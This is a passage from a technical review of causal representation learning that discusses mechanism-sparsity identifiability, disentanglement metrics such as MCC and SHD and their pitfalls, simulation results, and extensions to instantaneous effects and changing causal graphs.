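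The encoder is a further approximation. The ELBO is lower than the true log probability by exactly the divergence between the encoder's distribution and the true posterior, the distribution of the latent variables given all the images and actions. Training may therefore favor a slightly wrong model whose posterior is easier to represent. The encoder processes one image at a time, so it can't use earlier frames to correct for noise. Those frames could help in the simulations, where the observation noise and the random variation of the latent variables both have a standard deviation of 0.01. The encoder also treats its errors in different variables as independent, so it can't represent the correlated errors that arise when, for example, an image barely changes if the robot moves slightly right and the ball slightly left.

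Training can also get stuck at a local optimum, where no small change improves the model but a very different model would be better. For example, training may remove a true edge and keep a false one, so the graph has the right number of edges but not the right ones. Comparing the ELBO of several runs with the same limit can reveal this failure, unless all the runs share it.

*Towards Identifiable Representations under Misspecified Structure* (2026) includes a theoretical result on approximate recovery of groups of variables, but leaves approximate recovery of individual variables to future work.

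### Choosing the number of edges

The ideal value of $\beta$ is the number of edges in the true graph, which is unknown. Lachapelle and Lacoste-Julien suggested cross-validation, which means choosing the $\beta$ that gives the best fit on data held back from training. In the journal version, Lachapelle and colleagues reject selection by fit alone, because the best-fitting models are often not the most disentangled ones. This objection seems right, because a model with more edges can represent everything that a model with fewer edges can. With plenty of data, its fit need not be worse, even if its variables are mixed.

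Lachapelle and colleagues instead adapt unsupervised disentanglement ranking (UDR), which Duan and colleagues proposed in 2020. For each candidate limit, they train the model from several random starting points, compute the MCC between the learned variables of every pair of runs, and take the median as the limit's score. They choose the limit with the highest score, which doesn't require knowing the true variables. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (2025) also compares runs from different random starts when the true variables are unknown.

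UDR assumes that disentangled models must learn the same variables up to order and scale, while entangled models can each learn a different mixture. But runs can also agree on the wrong variables. On one simulated dataset, with ten latent variables and a non-diagonal temporal graph, agreement between runs stopped tracking the quality of the variables when the limit was very strict. This happened because of runs with fewer than ten of the 100 possible edges.

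Lachapelle and colleagues therefore discard any limit that produces fewer edges than there are latent variables. This filter makes sense for a temporal graph in which every variable depends on its own past, since such a graph has at least one edge per variable. But it can fail for action graphs. In the scene where only the remote control is informative, the true graph has one edge for three objects, so the filter would reject any limit that recovers it.

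Graphs that allow only partial disentanglement are a problem for UDR too. If a ball's two coordinates have the same causes and effects, two equally good runs may use different axes for them. This lowers the agreement score even when the limit is correct.

The method must also be given the number of latent variables, which Lachapelle and colleagues always set to the true value. *CausalVerse* (2025), a benchmark built from detailed simulations, points out that this number is usually unknown in real applications.

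### Comparing learned variables with true ones

In a simulation, the true latent variables are available for checking the result. In symbols, the most common measure, MCC, is the average correlation under the best one-to-one matching $\pi$:

$$\text{MCC} = \max_\pi \frac{1}{d_z} \sum_{i=1}^{d_z} \big|\mathrm{corr}(z_i, \hat z_{\pi(i)})\big| .$$

A second measure, $R$, tests whether the learned variables contain the right information, even if they mix the true variables together. It is the correlation between each true variable and its linear regression prediction from all the learned variables, averaged over the true variables. For a single variable, $R$ is the square root of $R^2$, the share of variance that the regression explains.

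Rotating two independent variables with variance 1 by 45 degrees gives the coordinates $u_1$ and $u_2$ from the earlier examples. Every correlation between a true and a rotated variable has size $1/\sqrt2$, so the MCC is about 0.71 whichever way we match them. But a linear regression can undo the rotation exactly, so $R = 1$. A high $R$ with a much lower MCC is the usual sign that a model has found the right information but not separated the variables.

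In this example the MCC is 0.71 even though neither variable is separated, so the score is not the fraction of variables recovered. No other rotation of the pair gives a lower score. The MCC can also be high when a few variables are still mixed. If eight of ten variables are recovered perfectly and the other two are mixed in this way, the MCC is 0.94.

MCC is low for partially disentangled models even when they are as good as the theory allows, so Lachapelle and colleagues introduce $R_{\text{con}}$. It works like $R$, but predicts each true variable only from the learned variables that the true graph allows it to depend on. If the graph allows the two variables in the example to mix, $R_{\text{con}}$ is 1. If it requires them to separate, $R_{\text{con}}$ is 0.71, the same as the MCC. Each regression uses at least as many learned variables as the measure below it, so

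$$0 \le \text{MCC} \le R_{\text{con}} \le R \le 1 .$$

All three scores measure linear relationships, although disentanglement allows any invertible rescaling. If a model learns $z^3$ instead of a Gaussian variable $z$ with mean 0, it has separated the variable perfectly, but the correlation between $z$ and $z^3$ is only about 0.77. This matters little in the Gaussian simulations that meet the theory's conditions, because the remaining ambiguity there is linear. For other data, rank correlation avoids the problem as long as the rescaling is invertible.

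For the graph, Lachapelle and colleagues use the structural Hamming distance (SHD). They reorder the learned variables according to the matching from the MCC and count the edges that differ from the true graph:

$$\text{SHD} = \frac{\text{number of wrong edges}}{d_a d_z + d_z^2} .$$

The denominator is the number of possible edges, where $d_a$ is the number of actions and $d_z$ is the number of latent variables. A low SHD is easy to get when the true graph is sparse. For example, if the true graph has 10 of 100 possible edges, a learned graph with no edges has an SHD of 0.10.

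A perfect graph also does not guarantee that the learned variables are separate. If two robots each depend only on their own past, with equal strength and equal noise, the 45-degree rotation mixes their positions but leaves the temporal graph unchanged. The SHD is then 0, but the MCC is 0.71 if the robots' positions are independent with equal variance.

### When the scores mislead

MCC remains the standard measure. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (Joshi, Saulus and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 62 papers on causal representation learning and nonlinear ICA and found that 25 used MCC and nine used $R^2$. *Identifiable World Models from Pretrained Diffusion Representations* (2026) also uses MCC, along with $R^2$ for blocks of variables and a comparison of the graphs.

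The main weakness that Joshi and colleagues identify matters for mechanism sparsity, because the theory allows latent variables to be strongly correlated over time, like the positions of a robot and the ball it keeps pushing. Suppose a model learns

$$\hat z_1 = z_1 + 0.5\, z_2, \qquad \hat z_2 = 0.5\, z_1 + z_2 ,$$

where both true variables have variance 1 and their correlation is $\rho$. By the formula that Joshi and colleagues derive, the correlation between each true variable and its match is

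$$\frac{1 + 0.5\rho}{\sqrt{1.25 + \rho}} .$$

The MCC is 0.89 if the true variables are uncorrelated and 0.99 if their correlation is 0.9, even though the model mixes them in the same way in both cases.

Correlation can also bias the MCC downward. For the average and the gap from the 45-degree rotation, a correlation of 0.9 between the positions lowers the MCC from 0.71 to 0.60, because the gap is then only weakly correlated with either position. The MCC therefore depends on the data as well as the mixing, so scores from systems with different correlations are not directly comparable. Joshi and colleagues recommend $R^2$ for correlated variables, but it can't replace the MCC here because it doesn't distinguish separated variables from a linear mixture of them.

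MCC can also be high by chance when there are few samples. With many learned variables to choose from, the matching picks out accidental correlations. Joshi and colleagues measured an MCC of 0.83 on pure noise, with two samples per learned variable and as many learned variables as true ones. This effect is roughly $\sqrt{2 \log m / n}$ for $m$ learned variables and $n$ samples, though the formula underestimates it when samples are scarce. For ten variables and 10,000 samples it gives about 0.02, so chance is a minor concern in simulations of that size, but it is a serious one for models with thousands of coordinates and a few hundred labelled examples. A simple safeguard is to report the score of a random encoder of the same size.

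If a model has fewer coordinates than there are true variables, an MCC that averages only over matched pairs leaves out the unmatched variables. Joshi and colleagues show that an encoder that keeps one of ten variables can get a perfect score this way.

Papers sometimes use the name MCC for different scores. *Disentangling Dynamical Systems* trains small neural networks to predict each true variable from each learned one, then averages the best $R^2$ for each true variable and calls the result MCC. For independent Gaussian variables rotated by 45 degrees, this score is about 0.5, while the standard MCC is about 0.71. It also allows two true variables to be matched to the same learned one. MCC scores are therefore not comparable between papers that define MCC differently.

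*The Third Pillar of Causal Analysis?* (Yao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proposes an alternative, T-MEX, which tests whether a learned variable still depends on a true one when all the other true variables are held fixed. The score counts the mismatches between the test results and the pattern of dependence that the theory predicts. In one simulation, a well-trained model's coordinate was supposed to measure only the first of three causally related variables. It predicted the other two with $R^2$ values of 0.75 and 0.80 because the variables were related, but its average T-MEX score was only 0.12. When the researchers deliberately mixed the other two variables into the coordinate, the $R^2$ values for those variables fell to 0.54 and 0.66, while T-MEX rose to 2.

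T-MEX could suit partial disentanglement well, since the predicted pattern can be an entanglement graph that leaves some variables mixed. But its statistical tests sometimes detect dependencies that don't exist. Checking complete disentanglement of ten variables means testing for 90 dependencies that should be absent, so at the usual 5% error rate even a perfect model could average 4.5 mismatches. Yao, Huang and colleagues recommend correcting for the number of tests when all the tests use the same data.

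## What happens in simulations when the assumptions hold and when they fail?

A trained model can end up with the wrong variables for two reasons. In a failure of identifiability, a wrong model fits the data as well as the true one and needs no more edges, so the learning rule does not favor the true model. In a failure of estimation, the learning rule would favor the true model given enough data, but there is too little data or training does not find that model. More data or better training can fix only the second kind of failure. We know the equations in a simulation, so we can often tell which failure occurred.

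### Ten hidden variables and 20 observed numbers

Lachapelle and colleagues simulate systems with ten latent variables. The decoder is a neural network with random weights that turns these into 20 observed numbers. Its weight matrices have orthogonal columns, which makes it invertible. Each dataset contains a million examples, because the theorems assume unlimited data.

In the action datasets, ten actions with random values between −2 and 2 set the means of the latent variables, and the past has no influence. The temporal datasets have no actions, and each example is a sequence of two steps.

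The simplest graphs give each variable a single cause, either its own action or its own past. The harder action graph arranges the variables in a ring and has each action affect two neighbouring variables, so it contains 20 of the 100 possible edges. In the harder temporal graph, each variable depends on its own past and that of every lower-numbered variable, which gives 55 edges. All these graphs meet the graphical criterion, so the theory guarantees complete disentanglement if the effects vary enough.

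Sine waves provide that variation. In the harder action dataset, the mean of variable $i$ is

$$\mu_i = \sum_{\ell \in \mathrm{Pa}_i^a} \sin\Big(\frac{i+2}{\pi}\, a_\ell + i - 1\Big).$$

Two variables that share an action respond to it at different frequencies, so the ratio of the two effects changes with the action, as the sufficient influence assumption requires. The harder temporal dataset adds similar waves, half as high, to each variable's previous value.

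The baselines are iVAE, which uses the actions; PCL and SlowVAE, which use the order in time; and TCVAE, which uses neither. TCVAE is a variational autoencoder with an extra penalty on dependence between the learned variables. The best weight for this penalty was almost always 1, which makes TCVAE an ordinary variational autoencoder. An untrained encoder with random weights and an encoder that learns directly from the true variables serve as the low and high extremes.

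Most of these datasets favor mechanism sparsity over the competing methods. The noise is Gaussian with constant variance, and in that case iVAE is guaranteed to recover the variables only up to a linear mixture. The harder temporal graph also violates the assumption behind PCL and SlowVAE that each variable evolves independently of the others. The comparison shows that the competing methods' assumptions don't help on these datasets, but it doesn't show which method is best in general.

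### When every condition holds

Limiting the number of edges improved both the MCC and the learned graph on all four datasets, which included the simplest graphs and harder ones. Most baselines had a high $R$ but a low MCC, so they captured the right information without separating the variables. On the harder action dataset, the sparsity method reached an MCC of about 1 and an SHD of about 0. Lachapelle and colleagues trained each model from five random starting points, and the run with the median SHD got every edge right.

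Results were worse on the harder temporal dataset, where at least 20 or so of the 100 possible edges were wrong and the variables stayed mixed where the graph was wrong. The Gaussian version of the theory covers this dataset, so this is a failure of estimation. Lachapelle and colleagues suspect that finding the graph is the bottleneck. The encoder is probably not the cause, since the one trained on the true variables scored an MCC of 1.00 on two close variants of this dataset.

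Four more datasets have graphs that leave some variables mixed even in theory. As expected, the MCC was never close to 1 on these. But $R_{\text{con}}$, which allows the mixing that the graph permits, was nearly perfect on all four for at least one edge limit. The dependences missing from the learned variables also matched the predicted entanglement graph well, though not perfectly. These results test the theory more strictly than a high MCC would, because the theory specifies in advance which variables must separate and which may stay mixed.

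### When the effects do not vary enough

To violate the sufficient influence assumption, Lachapelle and colleagues keep the two harder graphs but replace the sine waves with randomly weighted sums, so each cause always acts in the same direction.

On the action dataset, the limit on edges raised the MCC from 0.62 to 0.86 and lowered the SHD from 0.80 to 0.13. The best baseline had an MCC of 0.61, and the untrained encoder had 0.37. By a rough calculation, a random rotation of ten independent variables with equal variance gives an MCC between 0.5 and 0.6, so the baselines did little better than a random rotation would.

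On the temporal dataset, the limit did not improve on the MCC of 0.62 reached without it. PCL scored 0.66, but its lead of 0.04 is no larger than the reported spread of either method's score. SlowVAE scored 0.71 when its settings were chosen with the help of the true variables, and 0.59 when they were chosen by agreement between runs.

Lachapelle and colleagues take both results as confirmation that sufficient influence matters. The equations suggest that the two shortfalls have different causes, though.

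In the temporal dataset, the variables are not identifiable. A case with two variables and numbers chosen for illustration shows why. Let the noise be equal and the next means be

$$0.8\,z_1 \quad \text{for } z_1, \qquad 0.3\,z_1 + 0.5\,z_2 \quad \text{for } z_2 .$$

In the turned coordinates $u_1$ and $u_2$ from the earlier examples, the means are

$$0.8\,u_1 - 0.3\,u_2 \quad \text{for } u_1, \qquad 0.5\,u_2 \quad \text{for } u_2 .$$

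Both models have three edges, so counting edges can't distinguish them. Their graphs also have the same shape, with one variable depending only on itself and the other depending on both variables.

The same thing happens with ten variables. The Schur decomposition, a standard result in linear algebra, gives one such rotated model for each order of the ten strengths with which the variables influence themselves. There are 3,628,800 orders, and only one belongs to the true variables. All the models have at most 55 edges and describe the dynamics exactly. If the starting values are independent Gaussians with equal variance, their distribution is the same after any rotation, so the models also fit the data equally well, and no training method could pick out the right one by fit and sparsity.

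In the action dataset, by contrast, mixing two variables adds edges. If one of two neighbours in the ring responds to actions 1 and 2 and the other to actions 2 and 3, the true model needs four edges for the pair. A rotation can cancel the effect of action 2 on one new coordinate, but that coordinate still responds to actions 1 and 3, and the other responds to all three, which makes five edges. Any other angle that mixes the pair gives six. For two variables with no action in common, mixing raises the number from four to eight.

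So no rotation of a single pair is as sparse as the true model. This doesn't rule out ties among mixtures of three or more variables, but it makes a failure of estimation plausible. A wrong model can need just one more edge than the true one, and if the effect on that edge is weak, the wrong model fits almost perfectly without it. Sufficient influence is a sufficient condition, not a necessary one, so the sparsest model may be the right one here even though the condition fails.

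### When the noise changes in size

Another pair of datasets keeps the sine waves but lets the variance of each latent variable depend on its causes. For some variables in the action dataset, the variance can change more than fiftyfold.

With actions, the limit raised the MCC from 0.70 to 0.98 and lowered the SHD from 0.80 to 0.03. The general theorem for actions covers this dataset, but the older theory for Gaussian variables with constant variance does not. The trained mechanisms have a constant variance, so they can't match the true distribution exactly. Given that mismatch, the result is better than one would expect from the theorem alone. iVAE reached an MCC of only 0.59, although its stronger guarantee relies on changing variances. The dataset seems to meet iVAE's other conditions, and if it does, the low score is also a failure of estimation.

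The sparsity method did about as well on the temporal dataset as it had with constant variance. The method scored 0.62 without the limit, and no baseline scored above 0.58. The improvement from the limit is surprising at first because neither temporal theorem applies. The general theorem requires actions or a memory longer than one step, and the Gaussian theorem requires constant variance.

However, the theorems' conditions are sufficient, not necessary, so a system can fail them even when no other sparse model fits its data. The means in this dataset are the same as in the harder temporal dataset, so they still vary in ways that a model that mixes the hidden variables can only fit with extra edges.

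The gain probably comes from the graph. The changing variance could also help, since methods such as TDRL use it to separate variables without any sparsity, but mechanisms with constant variance can't represent such changes, and the model left the variables mixed without the limit. The result suggests that the theorem could be extended to more systems, but it isn't a test of the theorem.

### Random graphs, from sparse to dense

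The graphs so far were chosen by hand. Lachapelle and colleagues also draw graphs at random, including each edge with a fixed probability. They set the limit to the true number of edges. In the temporal graphs, every variable depends on its own past, so the probability applies only to the other edges.

The last column of the table gives the average number of entries, out of 100, that the true graph allows in the entanglement graph. A value of 10 means the true graph guarantees complete disentanglement.

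| Graph and edge probability | MCC without limit | MCC with limit | $R$ with limit | SHD with limit | Dependences allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions, 10% | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.00 | 45.0 |
| Actions, 20% | 0.67 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.01 | 25.8 |
| Actions, 40% | 0.67 | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.06 | 15.8 |
| Actions, 60% | 0.69 | 0.88 | 0.99 | 0.14 | 15.8 |
| Actions, 90% | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.97 | 0.21 | 45.0 |
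| Time, 10% | 0.66 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 10.2 |
| Time, 20% | 0.63 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.08 | 10.2 |
| Time, 40% | 0.61 | 0.82 | 0.98 | 0.27 | 10.2 |
| Time, 90% | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.98 | 0.20 | 26.1 |

For actions, we can derive the last column from the rule that an action separates variable $i$ from another variable's coordinate if it affects $i$ but not the other variable. With edge probability $p$, a given action does this with probability $p(1-p)$, so the expected number of allowed entries is

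$$10 + 90\,\big(1 - p(1-p)\big)^{10} .$$

This is the same for $p$ and $1-p$, so graphs with 10% and 90% of the edges allow the same amount of mixing on average, but they fail in different ways.

At 10%, the learned graph is almost perfect, but the MCC is only 0.69 because no action affects some of the variables. The probability that all ten actions miss a given variable is $0.9^{10}$, or about 35%. If the method recovered every variable that some action affects and learned nothing about the rest, the average score would be about 0.65 at 10%, 0.89 at 20% and 0.99 at 40%. The measured MCCs of 0.69, 0.85 and 0.94 are close to these values.

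Linear mixing would not explain the low $R$, because a regression could undo it. Lachapelle and colleagues suspect that very sparse graphs often violate the condition that makes the remaining ambiguity linear. A variable without an action is pure Gaussian noise, and a wrong model can rotate several such variables by an angle that depends on the other variables, as in the earlier example with the tree and the ball. That is a failure of identifiability, but estimation may also fail. These variables have a standard deviation of only 0.01, the same as the observation noise, so the encoder may be unable to estimate them accurately.

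At 90%, almost every variable receives actions and $R$ is high, but the limit doesn't help. The theoretical guarantee is weaker here because the graph allows 45 dependences, but $R_{\text{con}}$ should still be close to 1. It is 0.78 with the limit and 0.81 without it.

The limit did little to help training recover the true graph. That graph lacks about ten edges, so training has to remove about ten. Removing none would give an SHD of 0.10, and removing ten at random would make about 18 entries wrong, for an SHD of 0.18. The measured SHD is 0.21, so training did no better than chance at choosing which edges to remove. A completely mixed model needs only about ten more edges than the true one, and it may lose little accuracy by dropping its ten weakest.

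The results at 40% and 60% also suggest that denser graphs are harder to learn. Graphs at both levels allow 15.8 dependences on average, but the MCC falls from 0.94 at 40% to 0.88 at 60%, and the number of wrong edges more than doubles.

Sparse temporal graphs do much better than sparse action graphs because every variable has at least one cause, its own past. This also restricts mixing, since one variable may depend on another's coordinate only if each directly influences the other. At an edge probability of 10%, that is true of one pair in a hundred.

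At 40%, the temporal graphs still guarantee nearly complete disentanglement, $R$ is 0.98, and there are a million examples. Yet the MCC is 0.82, and about 27 of the 100 possible edges are wrong. This is the clearest failure of estimation in the table. The MCC has a spread of 0.16, compared with 0.01 at 20%, so some runs went much better than others, perhaps because training sometimes gets stuck.

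A likely reason is that a temporal edge connects two learned coordinates, while an action edge has a known action at one end. A false temporal edge may look necessary until both its coordinates are separate. Training could remove any of the roughly 46 true edges before the false ones, then fit the coordinates to the wrong graph. Starting some runs from the true variables and graph would help test this. If those runs reached a better objective than ordinary ones, the optimisation would be the cause.

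### What the simulations take for granted

These experiments show that the principle can work, and that the theory often predicts which variables will separate. They can't show how often real systems have suitable graphs, because the researchers chose the graphs. The researchers also chose an invertible decoder, latent variables with no instantaneous effects, and sine waves that provide sufficient influence.

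The method is also given the number of latent variables and, in the random-graph experiments, the number of edges, both of which are hard to know outside a simulation. The experiments use a million examples and ten variables, so they show little about how quickly performance falls when data are scarce.

The simulated data, twenty numbers from a random network, are also much simpler than video. Members of the team built image datasets and ran experiments on them for the 2022 version, but left these out of the published paper.

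### A comparison on known equations

Trenta, Massidda and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying ODEs from Unstructured Data with Causal Representation Learning*, provide a comparison from another group. They use the sparsity method and CITRIS to find the variables of simulated physical and biological systems, and then search for the equations that govern them. One system is the Lotka–Volterra model of predators and prey. Another is the Lorenz system, which has three variables and describes convection in the atmosphere:

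$$\dot z_1 = \sigma(z_2 - z_1), \qquad \dot z_2 = z_1(\rho - z_3) - z_2, \qquad \dot z_3 = z_1 z_2 - \beta z_3 .$$

A dot marks a rate of change, and $\sigma$, $\rho$ and $\beta$ are constants. A fixed nonlinear function turns the variables into 128 observed numbers.

Neither system has a very sparse temporal graph. In the predator–prey model, both variables influence themselves and each other, so all four possible edges are present. The Lorenz system has eight of nine possible edges, missing only the one from $z_3$ to $z_1$. The data used to learn the variables include occasional interventions on each variable, which can provide the sparsity missing from the dynamics.

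On the Lorenz system, Trenta and colleagues found that the sparsity method separated the variables less well than CITRIS did. CITRIS uses target labels, which may explain some of the gap. We can't tell from this result whether the sparsity method failed because the variables weren't identifiable or because it estimated them poorly.

Their work also shows that perfectly separating the variables can still leave equations that are harder to discover and interpret. For example, if a variable obeys $\dot z = -z$ but the model learns $\hat z = e^z$, the learned variable obeys the more complicated equation $\dot{\hat z} = -\hat z \ln \hat z$. Trenta and colleagues therefore add a step that rescales each learned variable to make the equations as simple as possible. When they gave this step perfectly separated variables, it recovered the equations with negligible error, so the quality of the separation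 limited the results.

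## Can variables still be recovered when effects are immediate or sparsity changes over time?

The theorems so far assume that data are sampled often enough that every cause appears at least one observation before its effect, and that a single graph describes the whole recording. Both assumptions can fail in ordinary data. Researchers have found ways to drop them, but each method requires a new assumption.

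### A chain observed too slowly

Suppose the first of three latent variables influences the second, and the second influences the third:

$$z^{t+1} = A z^t + n^{t+1}, \qquad A = \begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & 0 & 0 \\ 0.5 & 0.9 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.5 & 0.9 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The noise terms are independent Gaussians with variance 1. If we observe only every second step, two steps of the system become one step of the data:

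$$z^{t+2} = A^2 z^t + \big(A n^{t+1} + n^{t+2}\big).$$

The influences and the covariance of the combined noise are now

$$A^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.81 & 0 & 0 \\ 0.9 & 0.81 & 0 \\ 0.25 & 0.9 & 0.81 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad AA^\top + I = \begin{pmatrix} 1.81 & 0.45 & 0 \\ 0.45 & 2.06 & 0.45 \\ 0 & 0.45 & 2.06 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The first variable now has a direct edge of strength 0.25 to the third, because its influence can pass through the second variable between two observations. This edge by itself does little to hinder recovery, because the graph now has the same shape as the one for the tree, the robot and the ball, which separates all three variables.

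The main problem is correlated noise. A disturbance to the first variable at the skipped step affects the second variable before the next observation, so their noise has a correlation of 0.23. The variables are therefore no longer independent given the observed past, and reordering or rescaling them doesn't remove the dependence. A model that assumes this independence cannot represent the true variables.

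But such a model can still fit the data perfectly with the wrong variables. One version keeps $z_1$, replaces $z_2$ with roughly $z_2 - 0.25\,z_1$, and adjusts $z_3$ in a similar way. Its noise is independent and it has no more edges than the true graph, so neither fit nor sparsity rules it out. The true and learned second variables have a correlation above 0.99, so this mixing would barely lower the MCC. It still matters for simulating interventions, because raising the first variable by 1 while holding the learned second variable fixed would also raise the true second variable by 0.25.

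The simplest remedy for instantaneous effects is to sample faster. *Learning Temporally Causal Latent Processes from General Temporal Data* (2021) lists these effects as one of its two main limitations and notes that their number depends on the time resolution. But faster sampling isn't possible for existing recordings, and some effects remain instantaneous at any practical frame rate. In *On the Identification of Temporally Causal Representation with Instantaneous Dependence*, Li, Shen and colleagues (2024) give the example of a knee and an ankle, whose positions constrain each other at every moment. A model that ignores this constraint can predict a leg bent at an impossible angle.

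### Sparsity with instantaneous effects

Some methods allow instantaneous effects if the targets of interventions are recorded. Li and colleagues' method, IDOL, uses sparsity instead. It drops the assumption that the latent variables are independent given the past, but requires the influences within and between time steps to form a sparse pattern that distinguishes the variables.

The relevant edges belong to an undirected network of conditional dependence, where two variables share an edge unless they are independent given all the others. A direct influence normally creates an edge, and so does a shared effect. For example, if a robot and a ball both push a cart within one time step, we can infer something about the ball's position from the robot's once we know where the cart went. The robot and the ball therefore share an edge even if neither influences the other.

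A variable $j$ is an intimate neighbour of variable $i$ if it shares an edge with $i$ and with every other neighbour of $i$. Li and colleagues call a latent process sparse if no variable has an intimate neighbour. An alternative version of the condition allows a variable to have intimate neighbours if one of its direct effects has none. The condition closely resembles the earlier rule for temporal graphs, with neighbours in place of parents and children. Variable $i$ can mix with variable $j$ only if $j$ shares all of $i$'s other connections.

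Suppose variable 1 influences variable 2 and variable 2 influences variable 3, all within the same step, while each variable also depends on its own past. The only edges within a step are 1–2 and 2–3. Variable 2 is the only neighbour of variables 1 and 3, so it is automatically an intimate neighbour of both. Variable 2 has no intimate neighbours, because 1 and 3 don't share an edge.

We can resolve the remaining cases using neighbouring time steps. The earlier value of variable 1 shares an edge with the current value of variable 1 but not with that of variable 2, so variable 2 is no longer an intimate neighbour of variable 1. To rule out variable 2 as an intimate neighbour of variable 3, we need the later value of variable 3. The earlier value does not work because it and the current value of variable 2 both influence the current value of variable 3, so they share an edge.

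The theorem assumes an invertible decoder without observation noise, a smooth and positive density for the latent variables, and past values that change their distribution in enough ways. If the true network is sparse in the sense above, a model that fits perfectly with the fewest edges recovers every variable up to order and an invertible rescaling. If any two variables joined by an edge within the same step also have different causes in the previous step, the directions of the instantaneous effects can be recovered too. When some intimate neighbours remain, Li and colleagues expect partial disentanglement, where each variable can be mixed only with its intimate neighbours.

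### How the proof changes

The proof again compares second derivatives of the true and learned log densities. If two learned coordinates $k$ and $l$ don't share an edge, the learned log density has a mixed derivative of zero with respect to them. The chain rule writes this zero as a sum with one term for each true variable, one for each true edge, and further terms for the curvature of the entanglement map $v$ and for its determinant. Differentiating once more, by a past variable, removes the determinant. If the past varies enough, the remaining terms can't cancel, so

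$$\frac{\partial v_i}{\partial \hat z_k}\,\frac{\partial v_i}{\partial \hat z_l} = 0 \quad \text{for every } i, \qquad \frac{\partial v_i}{\partial \hat z_k}\,\frac{\partial v_j}{\partial \hat z_l} = 0 \quad \text{for every true edge } i\text{–}j .$$

The second equation has the same role as the central fact in the earlier proof. If true variables $i$ and $j$ share an edge, every learned coordinate that $i$ depends on must share an edge with every other learned coordinate that $j$ depends on. By the pairing argument, the learned network then contains a copy of the true one. Choosing the fewest edges makes the two networks identical, and only intimate neighbours can still mix.

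Ruling out cancellation requires $2n + m$ different past values, where $n$ is the number of variables and $m$ is the number of edges within a step. For the chain with instantaneous effects, that is eight.

So far the argument covers only edges within a step, but the chain also needs edges to the past and the future. Li and colleagues extend the variability condition to a window of several steps, using the states just before the window as the source of variation. As written, the condition fails for a system with one step of memory, because the state before the window directly influences only the window's first step and the required derivatives are zero for all later steps. For a three-step window, the system must have at least three steps of memory.

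*Causal Representation Learning with Instantaneous and Lagged Relations via Nonstationarity* treats edges between steps separately from edges within a step. Its method, iCReN, needs an observed label, such as the season or the environment, that changes the distribution of the noise. These changes rule out cancellation even when lagged effects span only one step. For each intimate neighbour $j$ of a variable $i$, some past or future variable must share an edge with $i$ but not with $j$. The learned model must not have more edges than the true one, either within steps or between them. Recovery therefore still depends heavily on sparsity.

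Neither theorem covers the slowly sampled chain. The iCReN paper shows that in a linear system with instantaneous effects, at most $2n$ of the vectors that measure variability can be linearly independent, but the proof requires $2n + m$. The same calculation applies to IDOL. For the slowly sampled chain, $n$ and $m$ are both 3, so the proof requires nine independent vectors and there are at most six.

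The chain also violates the sparsity condition. The noise terms of the first and third variables are uncorrelated, but their correlation is about −0.05 once we hold the second variable fixed. Similar calculations give an edge between every pair of variables, both in the same step and in consecutive observations, so every variable is an intimate neighbour of every other. Slow sampling creates many weak indirect dependences, so IDOL's condition seems better suited to systems that have few immediate effects to begin with, such as a skeleton whose joints connect only to nearby joints.

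### Results with instantaneous effects

Li and colleagues test IDOL on six simulated datasets with 3 to 16 latent variables. Its MCC is between 0.91 and 0.98 on the five that meet the sparsity condition, and 0.79 on the sixth, whose graph is dense. The theory predicts this pattern, but one dense dataset can't show whether the variables are unidentifiable there or just harder to learn.

TDRL, which assumes no instantaneous effects, scores 0.94, 0.87 and 0.90 on the three smallest datasets, and 0.59 on the one with 16 variables. A method can therefore ignore instantaneous effects and still score well on a small system. The low scores of two other competitors are hard to interpret. One requires the targets of interventions and the other requires the grouping of measurements, but Li and colleagues gave both random labels.

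IDOL does much worse in the iCReN paper's simulations, which use five latent variables, nonlinear mechanisms and Gaussian noise whose distribution changes. IDOL's MCC is 0.47 when the noise changes between environments and 0.53 when it changes continuously over time, compared with 0.95 and 0.96 for the better version of iCReN. The comparison favors iCReN because it uses the labels, which IDOL does not. The data may also violate IDOL's variability condition, which fails under additive Gaussian noise of constant variance. Even so, the gap suggests that IDOL's high scores depend on the kind of system Li and colleagues simulated.

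IDOL's training also differs from the theorem. Its networks map each latent variable and its possible causes back to independent noise, and the training objective penalizes the derivatives of this noise with respect to the other variables. This favors few directed influences, while the theorem depends on the number of undirected edges. When two variables cause the same effect, there is also an undirected edge between them, but the objective doesn't penalize that edge separately.

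### When the graph changes between regimes

A system can also switch between regimes with different graphs. Song, Li and colleagues (2024) address this case in *Causal Temporal Representation Learning with Nonstationary Sparse Transition*. Earlier methods need to observe the regime or assume that it follows a Markov chain, in which the next regime depends only on the current one. Song and colleagues instead assume that the influences from one step to the next are sparse. They still assume that the latent variables are independent given the past.

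An example with two robots shows how sparsity could reveal the regimes. Each robot's next position depends on its own past. In the mornings the second robot also follows the first, and in the afternoons the first follows the second. Each regime's graph then has three edges, or six in total. If a model mixes morning and afternoon steps in each regime, both graphs need all four possible edges, or eight in total, so the model with the correct regimes is sparser.

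Finding the regimes also helps to find the variables. If we pool mornings and afternoons, the graph is full and permits any mixing of the two robots. Within either regime, only one robot influences the other, and a graph of this kind separates them if the effects vary enough. But we can't detect a change of regime by counting edges if only the strength of the influences changes. For example, if the second robot always follows the first, but more closely in the afternoons, both regimes have the same graph.

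The iCReN paper also tests CtrlNS, the method of Song and colleagues, and reports MCCs of 0.43 and 0.40 on its two kinds of data. CtrlNS assumes there are no instantaneous effects, but these data contain them, so the scores show only that CtrlNS does poorly when its assumptions are violated.

Mechanisms may also change gradually, as when a person speeds up from walking to running. *TRACE* (Fan, Zhang and Cheng, 2026) models the changing mechanism as a weighted average of a few basic ones and recovers the weights over time. Its theorems rely not on sparsity but on labeled training data that show each basic mechanism separately, and on those mechanisms being different enough.

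### When the graph depends on the situation

Interactions often depend on the state of the system. Two robots, for example, affect each other only when they touch, so few influences are active at any moment, although every possible influence is active at some point. Lachapelle and colleagues include an edge in the graph if the influence is ever active, which makes the graph of the two robots full. Their theorem then does not guarantee that the robots' variables can be separated, and they leave this context-dependent sparsity to future work.

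Counting the average number of active edges per step, rather than the total number of edges, could help. Suppose the robots touch in 2% of the steps, and that otherwise each depends only on its own past, with strengths 1 and 2. The true model has two active edges when the robots are apart and four when they touch, or 2.04 on average. In coordinates rotated by 45 degrees, all four edges are active whenever the robots are apart, so the average is at least 3.92. The total is four for both models, but the average favors the true one.

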